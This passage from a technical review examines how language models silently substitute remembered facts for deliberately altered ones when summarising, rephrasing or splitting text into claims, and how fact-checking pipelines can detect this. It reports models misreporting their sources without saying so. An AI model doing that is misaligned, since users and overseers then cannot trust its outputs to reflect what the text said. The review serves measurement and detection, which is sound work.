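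Suppose a model writes in a closed-book biography of Marie Curie that she won her first Nobel Prize in 1903, with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel. The tester then gives it the altered sentence "Marie Curie won her first Nobel Prize in 1906". The table gives both schemes' labels for four possible outputs, with the year as the altered entity.

| Output | Li and colleagues | Yen |
|---|---|---|
| Curie won her first Nobel Prize in 1906. | Faithfulness adherence | Legitimate: the source entails it |
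| Curie won her first Nobel Prize in 1903. | Harmful factuality | DI-CC |
| Curie won her first Nobel Prize in 1903, not 1906. | Dual presence | DI-CC |
| Curie shared her first Nobel Prize with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel. | Entity omission | DI-UE |

An output with the year 1908 misreports the source, but the first scheme would also count it as an omission because it contains neither year. Yen's scheme would exclude it. If the model wrongly remembered the year as 1905 and wrote that, the output would be an override, but the string search would label it an omission. A tester can catch such cases by searching for the closed-book answer as well as the original one.

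Dual presence also covers several behaviours. Li and colleagues read a sample of these outputs and found open corrections, confusion between names and invented connections between people. In one of their examples, the source mentions a film starring Leonardo DiCaprio and an award won by Brad Pitt, and the output puts both actors in an award-winning film. Someone has to read these outputs to find out which are overrides.

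### How the labels fail

String matching fails when an answer uses a different form of the name. Longpre and colleagues examined 40 answers that their program had matched to neither the old name nor the new one. Three were the old name in another form, such as "the astros" for "the Houston Astros", and five were versions of the new name. The memorisation ratio leaves out both kinds of answer.

Kortukov and colleagues used a small model trained to judge whether two answers mean the same, because exact matching treats "three" and "3" as different. When they went back to exact matching and dropped their filters, the share of Natural Questions items on which Llama2-7B seemed to keep a wrong answer rose from 1.4% to 7.3%. Many of these answers were already right and did not need correcting.

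Labelling by meaning can also miss real overrides. When Yen told the decomposer to correct errors using its own knowledge, 108 claims contained the original year instead of the altered one. The NLI-based procedure labelled 55 of them DI-CC and excluded 50. The model had written these years from memory, so many of the excluded claims were probably real overrides that the closed-book check missed. Yen therefore calls the DI-CC count for that instruction conservative.

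Under two other prompts, one neutral and one modelled on FActScore, the procedure flagged too many claims as DI-CC. Yen compared the 13 flagged cases with the biographies and describes two as real overrides, although the paper's abstract counts only one. Most of the others were broken sentences, including four copies of "Louis, Missouri, was an influential poet", apparently because the splitting had cut "St. Louis" at the full stop. Two more false alarms were claims that the biography did state.

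Yen was the only annotator and knew which prompt had produced each claim. Yen did not sample the claims labelled legitimate, so the number of overrides among them is unknown. NLI models can also miss a one-digit difference, a serious weakness in a test that shifts years. For altered years, a string search is the better first pass, after which a person reads the matches and a sample of the rest.

### Old names left in the passage

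A label can also be wrong because the source still contains the original name. If a tester changes "Marie Curie" to "Lise Meitner" in the first sentence but leaves "Curie" in the third, a summary that contains "Curie" matches part of its source. Replacing every exact match of the full name still leaves shorter forms in place. Ju and colleagues checked 200 passages automatically and found the original string in none of them, but such a check misses a surname that appears alone. They also drew the sample from only one of their two question sets. An example they print from the other set still gives the Maldives as the home of the rufiyaa, although the intended answer is Sri Lanka.

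Li and colleagues' paper is unclear about whether they altered later mentions of a repeated name. The text says that they altered all entities and counted the first appearance, but a table describes the first appearance as the altered one. To test how much repeated names matter, they excluded every entity that appeared more than once and repeated the analysis for GPT-4o's summaries with model-written replacements. This removed 45.8% of the entities in the first quarter of the documents, and the rate of harmful factuality there fell from 4.39% to 1.67%. They conclude that the overall pattern is unchanged, because the rate is still highest at the start of a document and lowest at the end.

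### Choosing the denominator

These percentages include omitted names in the denominator. A summary leaves out most names, and a model can't correct a name it doesn't mention. With the soft method, GPT-4o restored the original name in 5.35% of cases, kept the replacement in 10.66%, used both in 0.65% and used neither in 83.34%. Among cases where the summary used at least one of the two names, the harmful factuality rate was 5.35 / 16.66, or about 32%.

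The denominator can also create differences between groups. Names near the start of an article are more likely to appear in the summary, so they have more chances to count as corrected. The table gives recalculated rates for GPT-4o's summaries with model-written replacements, based on the figures Li and colleagues report.

| Harmful factuality by position in the document | First quarter | Middle half | Last quarter |
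|---|---|---|---|
| All entities, omissions included | 4.39% | 1.11% | 0.64% |
| All entities, omissions excluded | 11.2% | 8.5% | 6.8% |
| Entities mentioned once, omissions included | 1.67% | 0.98% | 0.64% |
| Entities mentioned once, omissions excluded | 7.4% | 8.5% | 6.8% |

The rate at the start is nearly seven times the rate at the end in the first row, but the difference has almost disappeared by the last row. For this model and method, most of the apparent effect of position therefore comes from repeated names and from what summaries leave out. With the soft method, excluding omissions reduces the gap between the first and last quarters from twelvefold (11.81% against 0.97%) to twofold (41% against 21%). Li and colleagues report no soft-method figures that exclude repeated names.

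Omissions also need a separate count, because a model might drop a statement that contradicts its beliefs. The run on the unaltered source shows how often the model omits the same statement when there is no conflict. If it omits the altered version more often, the conflict or the editing is affecting what it leaves out, and a rate that excludes omissions would hide this.

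## How often summaries and rewrites correct their source

Few of the details that summarisers invent are corrections. In an early study, Maynez and colleagues had annotators compare one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles with the articles. More than 70% of the summaries contained something the article did not support. Most of the unsupported material came from outside the article, and over 90% of this outside material was wrong.

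Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, found a much larger share of true additions. They checked 2,838 names, dates and numbers in 800 summaries that BART, a newer model, had written from the same collection of BBC articles. The articles supported about 68% of these items. Another 15.54% were unsupported but true, and 14.83% were unsupported and either false or impossible to confirm. In one summary, "Mr Juncker" became "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker", which was correct, although the article gave neither his title nor his first name. Cao and colleagues think such additions can help the reader. They trained their own summariser with a penalty for false additions but not for true ones.

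Neither study measured how often a model corrects its source. The BBC's articles are mostly accurate, so the models had little to correct, and Cao and colleagues set aside the 1.94% of items that misrepresented the article.

### Corrections in summaries

Li and colleagues used their soft and hard methods to replace the names in 1,000 randomly chosen Wikipedia texts, then told eight models to "Summarize the given text". They count a name as corrected if the summary contains the original and not the replacement. The table gives their correction rates for all altered names, followed by rates calculated from their results for only the names that a summary mentions in either form.

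| Model | Soft: all altered names | Soft: names mentioned | Hard: all altered names | Hard: names mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.88% | 33% | 2.53% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 5.35% | 32% | 2.11% | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.81% | 19% | 1.51% | 8% |
| o1 | 3.88% | 25% | 1.91% | 10% |
| o4-mini | 7.65% | 41% | 3.54% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.78% | 20% | 1.86% | 6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.84% | 13% | 1.51% | 6% |
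| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.88% | 6% | 1.52% | 5% |

The rates for all altered names are low mainly because the summaries leave out most names. The hard method probably better reflects ordinary documents, because its replacements usually fit the sentence and resemble mistakes a careful writer might make. On these replacements, the models corrected 5% to 14% of the names they mentioned. Even this range may be too high for private documents, because the models have probably seen many of these Wikipedia articles in training. The prompt also did not discourage corrections, and adding an instruction to use only the text roughly halved GPT-4o's rate with the soft method.

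In its summaries, GPT-4o restored 11.81% of softly altered names from the first quarter of a text, 2.35% from the middle half and 0.97% from the last quarter. Li and colleagues suggest that models may give more weight to the start of a text, or that Wikipedia articles may put their most important information there. The placement of important information seems to explain more of the difference, since the gap is much smaller among names that the summaries mention. When GPT-4o rephrased the texts, a task that should keep most names, the three rates were 18.0%, 16.6% and 13.7%.

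Li and colleagues also tested names that are central to a text. They had a model summarise the original, then altered only the names that appeared in that summary. GPT-4o restored 20.51% of these names with the soft method and 7.04% with the hard method, between three and four times its rates for all names. Much of the increase comes from summaries mentioning central names more often. Among the names mentioned, the soft rate rises only from 32% for all names to 43% for central ones, and the hard rate stays at about 10%. Overall, central names are still more likely to be corrected in a summary.

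### Rephrasing and question answering

The prompt for the rephrasing task was "Rephrase the given text while preserving its meaning". GPT-4o restored 10.47% of names altered by the soft method, about twice its rate for summaries, and 2.28% of names altered by the hard method, close to its rate for summaries. But rephrased texts keep more of the names. With the soft method, GPT-4o corrected 20% of the names it mentioned when rephrasing and 32% when summarising, and with the hard method it corrected 4% and 10%. All eight models corrected a smaller share of the names they mentioned when rephrasing, with both methods. This fits the contrast that Sun and colleagues found between copying a passage and answering from it, since rephrasing stays closer to the source than summarising does.

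When Li and colleagues altered every name with the hard method, 44% of the names did not appear in GPT-4o's rephrased texts in either their original or altered form. When they altered only the names in one part of a text, about 6% were missing. The 44% figure is hard to explain, because a paraphrase should not lose nearly half the names in a text. It is safer to rely on the correction rates among names that do appear, which are similar in both kinds of run.

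The question-answering test used only questions that a model had answered correctly from the unaltered text. In the multiple-choice version, the model chose between the original name and its replacement in the altered text. With hard replacements, GPT-4.1 chose the name in the text 63.7% of the time, GPT-4o 67.3% and Llama-3.2-3B 83.3%. With soft replacements, GPT-4.1 chose the name in the text only 40.1% of the time and usually chose the original name instead.

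The models went against the text much more often on these multiple-choice questions than in their summaries, perhaps because the questions include the original name, while a summariser has to produce it without help. The original was also always option A, so a tendency to pick the first option would look like reliance on memory. In the open-ended version, GPT-4o gave the exact replacement 74.0% of the time with the hard method. Not all the other answers were corrections, because exact matching also rejects the replacement when it is written in a different form.

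In the question-answering test, when Li and colleagues altered only the last quarter of each text, GPT-4o chose the replacement name just 1.5% of the time. Most of the questions were probably about names important enough to appear in a summary, and those names tend to come early. In most cases, then, the text would still have contained the original name, and GPT-4o would have been right to choose it. The low rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-4o relied on memory over the text.

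### Outputs that contain both names

In roughly 0.5% to 1.6% of cases, a summary contained both the original name and its replacement. Li and colleagues describe three mechanisms behind these outputs. In error correction, the summary openly corrects the source. In conflation, it includes an invented connection between people or events. In confusion of names, it presents one thing with two names as two things, or two things as one. In their example of this last mechanism, International Business Machines announces new cloud services in the source, but in the output IBM expanded its services as International Business Machines made the announcement.

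They then had GPT-4.1 score a sample of the outputs from 0 to 5 for each mechanism. In summaries of texts altered by the hard method, average scores ranged from 1.2 to 2.5 for error correction and from 1.4 to 2.3 for conflation, but stayed below 0.4 for confusion of names. Confusion scored higher with the soft method, between 0.6 and 1.1, probably because that method does not rule out synonyms. GPT-4.1's summaries scored highest for error correction with both methods, although GPT-4.1 was grading itself.

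These scores are only indirect evidence about silent corrections. In every model's summaries, silent corrections were more common than outputs with both names. Conflation in particular may have little to do with memory, because a model can merge two people from a text even if it has no prior information about either.

### Recent models and real texts

Li and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier. Zahraei and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026, and two older models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Each of their documents presents a claim as the conclusion of a large study. In 248 of the documents that contradict what models believe, the claim is a plain factual or mathematical error, such as the Sun orbiting the Earth or a wrong value for an integral. When asked for a one-sentence summary with no system prompt, DeepSeek-V3 reversed the claim without saying so in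 8.5% of cases, GPT-4o in 7.7% and Claude in 4.4%. Claude reported the claim and then openly corrected it in another 25.4%. About four-fifths of these documents are mathematical, and a model can work out the right answer to those without having memorised it, so the rates may not apply to names and dates.

Zahraei and colleagues also repeated the test with an instruction to extract the study's conclusion in the document's own words. For most of the open-weight models, this produced the smallest difference between documents that matched their beliefs and those that contradicted them. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference was 45.4 percentage points, the largest in the study. That figure covers all 940 document pairs, including many with derogatory claims about social groups. Claude often refused to summarise such documents, so refusals may account for part of the difference. Still, asking for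 near-verbatim extraction is not a reliable safeguard for every model.

To test ordinary writing, the researchers collected 328 Reddit health posts that contained misinformation and had seven models summarise them. When the prompt simply asked for a summary, between 37.2% and 45.7% of each model's outputs were unfaithful by the researchers' standard. Yet only 2 of 4,592 outputs, including those written after step-by-step reasoning, silently reversed a post's claim. Most of the failures were hedges such as "the author claims", which many readers would consider a fair way to report a Reddit post. The overall rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often models override such posts.

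Models can also leave errors uncorrected in a task that they would correct if shown the false statement alone. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, gave eight models 300 false statements, first alone and then inside a request for a task. GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of the statements when they came alone but only 10.0% inside a task. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 80.0% to 13.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 99.0% to 68.3%.

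The test probably makes correction look rarer than it is in ordinary use. The requests discouraged unsolicited comments, and each statement appeared in up to ten versions of a request. Chen and colleagues report the number of tries before a model went along with the error, which suggests that a single failure was enough to count a statement as uncorrected. The false statements were also part of the user's request rather than a document the model was supposed to report. Even so, the results show that a model may repeat or build on a statement despite having closed-book knowledge that it is false, so that knowledge alone does not predict an override.

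Overrides are harder to identify when nobody has planted the error. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) lists the mistakes in summaries by five current models. One summary, by Gemini, calls a fact-checking method "FactCheck", although the source calls it "FaStFact". Both are names of real fact-checking tools. Gemini may have replaced an unfamiliar name with a familiar one from memory, or it may have misread the name because the two look similar.

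### Whether larger models correct more

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models correct their sources more often, and suggest this is because they know more about the world. The results support the trend within two model families when the soft method is used. GPT-4o restored about twice as many names as GPT-4o-mini, and the Llama rate rose from 1.88% with 1 billion parameters to 4.78% with 8 billion. With the hard method, the Llama models barely differed, at 1.52% and 1.86%. Li and colleagues found even this difference statistically significant, but their test treats each name as independent, although many of the names come from the same texts. The small reasoning model o4-mini had the highest rate of all eight models with both methods. This counts against the size trend, and also against their description of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, as more robust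 to this kind of error.

They also didn't ask the models closed-book questions, so they can't separate two explanations for the trend. A larger model may be more likely to override a source that contradicts its memory, or it may know more of the original names and so have more opportunities to restore them. The distinction matters little to someone auditing Wikipedia summaries, but it matters more for specialised documents, about which a large model may know no more than a small one.

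Zahraei and colleagues also found mixed results. On the 52 documents with false claims about plain facts, excluding mathematics, the larger model was less faithful to the source in two model families and more faithful in a third.

| Family | Smaller model | Faithful summaries out of 52 | Larger model | Faithful summaries out of 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 | 7B | 45 | 32B | 30 |
| Tulu-3 | 8B | 35 | 70B | 29 |
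| Gemma-3 | 12B | 41 | 27B | 46 |

Training can affect faithfulness as much as model size does. An earlier version of the 8B (8-billion-parameter) Tulu-3 model, which had only learned to imitate sample answers, summarised 49 of the 52 documents faithfully. The finished model, after further training that included learning from preferences between answers, summarised 35 faithfully. The same comparison for the 7B OLMo-3 model shows almost no change, from 44 to 45. Summaries counted as unfaithful may hedge or correct the source's claim openly instead of replacing it.

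Chen and colleagues' results are also mixed on whether larger models correct more. Inside a task, Qwen3.5-Plus corrected 79.7% of false statements and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B corrected 52.3%. But Llama-3.1-8B corrected 50.7%, about five times as many as GPT-5.1. These results suggest that larger models often correct more than smaller ones in the same family, but that differences between families are weak evidence about the effect of size. Anyone choosing a summariser should therefore test the candidates directly.

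Methods that make a model more factual can have a similar effect without changing its size. In *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?*, Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested five such methods on two versions of Llama-2-chat. The methods leave the model's weights unchanged and are meant to help it state what it already knows. The questions depended on false facts in the prompt. For example, a model might be told that Stan Lee created the wrestling programme *WWE Velocity*, then asked for the name of the creator's spouse. It would answer "Joan Lee" if it followed the prompt, or "Linda McMahon" if it relied on memory, because Vince McMahon created the programme.

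Every method reduced accuracy on the questions that required the model to follow the prompt. The largest drop came from TruthX, which adjusts a model's activations. TruthX raised the smaller model's score on a test of common misconceptions from 37.6% to 54.2%, but accuracy on the prompt-following questions fell from 82.5% to 26.5% when the model reasoned step by step. This fall of 56 percentage points, or 67.9% of the original score, is the largest in the paper's results table, although the abstract gives the largest fall as 69.7%.

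Some of this loss may be general damage to the models. The questions take several steps of reasoning, and a method called DoLa lowered the smaller model's score on them by 20 points and its FActScore from 63.8% to 61.3%. But Bi and colleagues also compared the logits of the competing answers. The methods lowered the logits for the facts in the prompt and raised those for the remembered facts, as greater reliance on memory would. The models are old and the task was question answering, so the size of the effect on a current summariser is unknown. A team that adds such a method to its pipeline should repeat its override tests afterwards, even if its fact-checking scores have improved.

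## How splitting a passage into claims can change what it says

A decomposer's overrides are harder to notice than a summariser's, because people rarely read its list of claims.

### FActScore step by step

Many fact-checking pipelines follow FActScore, which Min and colleagues built to score biographies that language models write. The automatic version has four steps:

1. Ask the model under test for a biography of a person, and set aside refusals.
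2. Cut the biography into sentences. Give each sentence to the decomposer, InstructGPT, with worked examples and the instruction "Please breakdown the following sentence into independent facts".
3. For each claim, retrieve five short passages from the person's Wikipedia page and ask another model whether the claim is true or false.
4. Calculate the share of claims that this model marks as true.

For a biography y, the score is

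f(y) = (1/|A|) Σ 1[a is supported by C],

where A is the list of claims in y, C is the knowledge source and the sum runs over every claim a in A. A supported claim adds 1 and an unsupported one adds 0. The FActScore of a model is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answers.

Min and colleagues state three assumptions: nobody could dispute whether the source C supports a claim, all claims matter equally, and C doesn't contradict itself. The formula also requires the list of claims A to contain the same statements as the text being scored, y. In practice, A is whatever the decomposer wrote, so if the decomposer changes a fact, the score is based on the changed version.

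In the version with human labels, annotators could revise InstructGPT's claims. They split claims further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%. These figures describe the size of the claims, so they don't show how often InstructGPT changed a fact.

A model's memory can also interfere with checking. One biography made the unsupported claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, but Wikipedia describes him as a Canadian architect. Several automatic checkers marked the claim as supported, including one that had retrieved passages in its prompt. Min and colleagues attribute this to a strong association between the name and the nationality.

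### Who takes the blame for a splitting error

In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) ran six decomposition methods on the same biographies and got a different FActScore from each. The metric attributes the whole score to the model that wrote the biography, although some of the error comes from the decomposer. They also argue that the decomposer only has to reproduce what the text claims, while the checker decides whether each claim is true. A decomposer that silently corrects the text breaks this division of labour.

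In one study, researchers tested decomposers, which split passages into claims, by counting how many claims were supported by the original sentence rather than by Wikipedia. Their own method produced 43.5 claims per biography, and the original sentences supported all but 1.2 of them. For a method based on grammatical analysis, the sentences supported only 86% of the claims. From a sentence about John Nash's bachelor's and master's degrees, that method derived the claim "The bachelor possessed a master's degree".

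One of the prompts included a rule against adding information missing from the sentence. When this prompt and the FActScore prompt, which has no such rule, were used with the same worked examples, the decomposer produced very similar claims. The examples seem to have influenced the output more than the wording of the instructions did. But these biographies contained no planted errors for the decomposer to correct, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether such a rule prevents overrides.

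### Making each claim stand alone

Splitting a text removes context that a checker may need. A checker can't verify "He was a director" without knowing who "he" is. FActScore's worked examples keep such pronouns, which is tolerable in a biography because nearly every claim is about one person and the checker's prompt names that person. Other texts need decontextualisation, which means rewriting a claim so that a reader can understand it alone, for example by replacing a pronoun, completing a name or adding background.

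*DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) measured how decontextualisation affects the scores of a fixed set of biographies. It tested decontextualising before splitting, decontextualising after splitting, and having a model do both in a single step.

| Claims given to the checker | Average FActScore |
|---|---|
| Split only | 33.0% |
| Split, then given context | 46.0% |
| Given context, then split | 44.6% |
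| Single step, version without context | 35.9% |
| Single step, version with context | 47.7% |

In the single-step method, adding context changed about 16% of verdicts from false to true and about 3% from true to false. Nearly half of the changes to true involved replacing a pronoun, which made it clear who the claim was about, so much of the rise in true verdicts is probably legitimate.

Adding context to a claim can also add errors. In one biography, "He began his wrestling career" became "Fuerza Guerrera, also known as Juan Conrado Aguilar Jáuregui, began his wrestling career". The added name belongs to a different Mexican wrestler. The checker marked the short claim as true and the longer one as false. Wanner and colleagues don't say whether the name came from the biography or from the model that added the context. To address the problem, they show the checker both versions and ask it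 to judge only the short one. This prevents errors in the added context from affecting the verdict, but it doesn't help if the decomposer has changed a fact in the short claim.

Some methods use the model's memory deliberately. In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) first prompt GPT-4 Turbo to check from memory whether several people or places share the name in a claim. If they do, the model picks a type of detail that would tell them apart, such as profession or year of birth, and then rewrites the claim using the full text as context. "Ann Jansson" becomes "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer", so that a checker doesn't accept evidence about a namesake. If the text doesn't mention her profession, though, the model may supply it from memory.

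Gunjal and Durrett also tested two simpler rewriting prompts to see how often extra detail makes a claim lose its support. They generated evidence that supported the original claim but left out another fact from the text. About 4% of all claims lost their support after rewriting with the stricter prompt, and 13% with the looser one. They checked these cases by hand and attributed 44% and 73% of them, respectively, to excessive detail, or roughly 2% and 10% of all claims.

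Yen has more direct evidence that a decomposer will add remembered details when prompted to. One test used vague biographies full of pronouns, and the model was told to replace vague phrases with specific details it knew. Of the resulting claims, 157 contained recalled details that were not in the source, covering 153 of the 191 people. Only five claims contradicted the source. Filling gaps from memory is therefore a different behaviour from overriding the source, at least in this model, and a prompt can cause a lot of gap-filling with very little overriding.

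### Lost and reworded content

A decomposer can also misreport a text without using its memory. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) describes a pipeline that checks the claims after splitting and repairs faulty ones. For example, it flags "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921" and replaces "He" with "Albert Einstein", the name in the original sentence. It also measures the share of the source's names, dates and numbers that appear in at least one claim. Before repair, that share was over 99% for all four decomposers on Wikipedia sentences, but only 82% to 95% on news items.

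This check would probably detect a silently corrected year, because the year in the source would be missing from the claims. But the rule-based repair might not fix the problem, because it appends the missing year to the most closely related claim, which could then contain both years.

Tran and colleagues also found that a FActScore-style prompt dropped the number from "1,000 years" and turned what people "said they thought" into a plain statement of their belief. *CAAFC* (2026) gives a similar example from another fact-checking system, in which the source sentence announces that the UK government "will combine" its weekly flu and covid reports from 8 October. Gemma 3 27B produced two claims from it, both in the past tense, including "The information was combined together from 8th October". The paper says this kind of error can't be detected automatically.

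Such changes can affect verdicts considerably. Tran and colleagues used the same model to check claims about covid after different kinds of splitting. The model was right 71.2% of the time with their method, 49.4% with the FActScore-style prompt and 69.1% with no splitting. Their paper gives two different rules for combining the verdicts on the separate claims, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

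Checking claims against outside evidence catches only some of the claims added during extraction. *MedRAGChecker* (2026), which describes a system for checking biomedical answers, reports that three of 50 inspected sets of extracted claims included a claim absent from the answer. An NLI model flagged these claims because the retrieved evidence did not support them. It would have accepted an added claim that the evidence did support, such as one that corrected an error in the answer without marking the change.

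### Seven instructions for the same biographies

The best evidence on overrides during splitting comes from Yen's main experiment, in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct split 176 biographies, each with a shifted year, into claims under seven conditions. The table shows how many claims the NLI-based procedure flagged as DI-CC.

| Condition | What the decomposer had to do | Claims | Flagged as DI-CC | Share of claims |
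|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting | Check each claim against its own knowledge and correct any errors | 1,449 | 62 | 4.3% |
| Correcting, with context-aware decoding | The same, with token choices that favour the source | 1,356 | 31 | 2.3% |
| Filling in details | Replace vague phrases with specific details it knows | 1,744 | 9 | 0.5% |
| FActScore-style | Split each sentence, following eight worked examples | 3,082 | 10 | 0.3% |
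| Formatting | Follow an instruction about layout | 1,730 | 5 | 0.3% |
| Neutral | Write atomic claims and replace pronouns | 1,748 | 3 | 0.2% |
| Passage only | Check against the biography alone and correct nothing | 1,799 | 3 | 0.2% |

Neither prompt length nor output length explains the difference. The formatting instruction was as long as the correcting one, and the model wrote more claims under the formatting and passage-only instructions than under the correcting one. The correcting instruction differs from the others in telling the model to change what it believes to be wrong. Inviting the model to fill in details from its own knowledge had a much smaller effect.

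Context-aware decoding chooses each token by amplifying the difference between the model's scores with and without the source text. It halved the number of flagged claims but also shortened the output by 6.4%, which would remove some flagged claims by chance. Yen estimated that dropping the same share of claims at random would have left 31.9% of biographies with at least one flagged claim, down from 34.1%. The actual figure was 16.5%, so the decoding method reduced overrides. Not asking for corrections reduced them much more, with no drawback. Yen did not combine the decoding method with the passage-only instruction.

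Yen checked the flagged claims by hand and found one real override under the neutral instruction (Serena Williams's year of birth) and one under the FActScore-style prompt (the date of Edmund Hillary's summit). Of the eight claims flagged under the passage-only and formatting instructions combined, five were real overrides. These also concerned very well-known facts, such as Muhammad Ali's year of birth.

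### Why the denominator matters

The 4.3% rate understates the harm of the correcting instruction. Each biography had one altered year but produced about eight claims under this instruction, most of them unrelated to that year. Even if the decomposer had corrected the year in all 176 biographies, in one claim each, the rate would have been 12% (176 of 1,449 claims).

Yen also searched for the years themselves. The next table counts only claims that contained either the altered year or the year the model originally wrote.

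| Instruction | Claims with either year | Claims with the original year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting | 170 | 108 | 63.5% |
| Neutral | 186 | 4 | 2.2% |
| FActScore-style | 189 | 5 | 2.6% |

Under the correcting instruction, the model restored the original year in almost two-thirds of the claims where it could have done so. The new denominator explains only part of the increase from 4.3%, because the 55 claims that the NLI procedure flagged would raise the rate to just 32%. The rest of the increase comes from the labelling.

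The same problem affects the low rates. Yen estimates from the hand check that the true rate is about one claim in 1,700 under the neutral instruction and one in 3,100 under the FActScore-style prompt. But the check covered only claims that the NLI procedure had flagged, and that procedure missed about half of the restored years under the correcting instruction. The year search found four candidates under the neutral instruction and five under the FActScore-style prompt, while the hand check confirmed only one under each. Some of the others may be harmless, for example if a biography mentioned the original year in another sentence. For claims about an altered year, the override rate without permission to correct is therefore probably between 0.5% and 3%.

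The override rate per altered fact is a better measure for comparing decomposers than the rate per claim, which falls whenever a decomposer splits the rest of the text more finely, even if it overrides the source just as often. The FActScore-style prompt produced more than twice as many claims as the correcting instruction, so their rates per claim are not directly comparable.

The correcting instruction did not reliably fix errors either. The model left the altered year in 62 of the 170 claims, although it had written the original year itself.

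### Following instructions or failing spontaneously

Yen concludes that DI-CC is better understood as the model following its instructions than as a spontaneous failure. The evidence is strong for this model and these texts, because changing only the instruction, from correcting to neutral, cut the share of claims with the original year from 64% to 2%. When overrides appear in a pipeline's claims, the first thing to check is whether the decomposer's prompt asks for accurate or corrected claims.

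The result doesn't show that decomposers in general preserve what their sources say. Yen tested one model with 7 billion parameters, compressed to save memory, and larger models in the same family often make more corrections. The only altered facts were years, which are easy to copy, and a year that is slightly off may look less suspicious than a wrong name. Results for names may differ, since GPT-4o changed some of the names altered by Li and colleagues back to the originals when asked only to rephrase a text. Rephrasing differs from splitting, but both require the model to restate every fact.

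The choice of famous people probably has the opposite effect. A model has learned their dates well, so it may override texts about obscure people less often. This fits the few overrides that occurred without permission, nearly all of which involved exceptionally famous facts. Yen also didn't measure how often overrides occur in ordinary text without planted errors, and says the results don't show how common they are in working pipelines.

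Some designers already guard against changes at this step. In *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026) have the decomposer copy claims word for word, so that the checker doesn't receive "silently corrected paraphrases". *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) shows the decomposer the answer but not the retrieved documents, so the documents can't influence the claims, though what the model learned in training still can.

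### What an override does to the score

Yen did not measure how overrides affect factuality scores, so this example is only an illustration. Suppose a text makes 20 claims, 2 of them false, and the checker never makes a mistake. The correct score is 18/20, or 0.90. If the decomposer silently corrects one of the false claims, the checker finds 19 supported claims and reports 0.95. The score is off by only 0.05, but the checker can now find only one of the two errors. This matters most to someone who uses the pipeline to find mistakes and not just to rank models.

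A wrong belief has the reverse effect. Suppose one of the 18 true claims is that Spain are the reigning football world champions, but the decomposer finished training before the 2026 final. It writes "Argentina" instead, and the checker, which has an up-to-date reference, marks the claim false. The score falls to 17/20, or 0.85, and the decomposer's error is counted against the writer.

In the same text, the decomposer may correct one false claim and make one true claim false. The score is then still 0.90, which is correct, but of the two claims marked as false, one is a real error and the decomposer introduced the other. A team that validates its pipeline only by comparing average scores with human scores would not notice these mistakes.

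In general, let p be the true share of correct claims, r the share of false claims that the decomposer corrects and s the share of true claims that it spoils. With a perfect checker, the measured score is

p + r(1 − p) − sp.

The second term is larger for worse texts, so silent correction narrows the score gap between good and bad writers. If r is 0.5 and s is 0, a writer with a true score of 0.90 gets 0.95 and one with a true score of 0.60 gets 0.80, which shrinks the gap from 30 points to 15.

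The value of r depends on which facts the decomposer has learned and the writer hasn't. In Yen's test, the decomposer had already produced the original year once. In a real error, where a model invents a date because it hasn't learned the right one, the same model is unlikely to correct it during splitting, though a stronger decomposer might. Silent correction is therefore a greater risk when a strong model splits a weaker model's output, which is a natural setup for an evaluation.

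In their study of decomposition methods, Wanner and colleagues recommend removing claims that the original sentence doesn't support. They found that this usually raised the FActScore, which fits their view that unsupported additions are often false. Removal doesn't fix a silent correction. If the pipeline in the example removes the corrected claim, 18 of the remaining 19 claims are true and the score is still about 0.95. To get back to 0.90, the pipeline has to replace the corrected claim with the false one in the text.

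## Checking the output against the source text

A pipeline has to find a claim that the decomposer has silently corrected before it can restore it. Several checks need only the source and the output, so they also work on commercial models whose activations users cannot see.

### Comparing numbers, dates and names

The simplest check is a program that lists every number, date and name in a claim and searches for each one in the source. If the source gives 1906 as the year of Marie Curie's first Nobel Prize and the claim gives 1903, the program doesn't find 1903 in the source and flags the claim. The program should first convert values to a common form, so that "27 July" matches "July 27".

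This check misses an override when the remembered value appears elsewhere in the source. Curie received her doctorate in 1903, so a biography that mentions the doctorate would contain that year. Searching only the sentence a claim came from avoids most of these misses. That is easy when a decomposer works sentence by sentence, but harder for a summary. The check also misses changes that reuse the same words. If a summary changes "the Sun orbits the Earth" to "the Earth orbits the Sun", both names still match the source.

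False alarms arise when a summary gives a person's age instead of the year of birth, or expands "Mr Juncker" to "Jean-Claude Juncker". Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, report a number rule's errors on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of 29,320 claims labelled by people as supported or unsupported by a given document. In their system, which their company sells, several models read each claim before the rule compares the claim's numbers with those in the document. The rule decided 136 verdicts, rejecting 29 unsupported claims and 107 supported ones. The models had probably caught the plainer errors already, so the rule might be right more often if it ran alone. Still, on ordinary text a mismatch should prompt a closer look at the claim rather than automatic rejection.

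### Checking each claim against its own passage

An NLI model can catch changes of meaning that involve no new name or number. The premise has to be the passage the claim came from, because an outside reference such as Wikipedia would support "1903". A fact-checking pipeline therefore needs to compare the claim with the passage, to check whether the decomposer reported the passage correctly, and with the reference, to check whether the claim is true.

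Yen compared the passage with the claims from the correcting instruction that contained either year. Of these, 108 had the original year and 62 had the altered one. The NLI model's contradiction score separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.998, which is equivalent to ranking about 13 of the 6,696 possible original-altered pairs wrongly.

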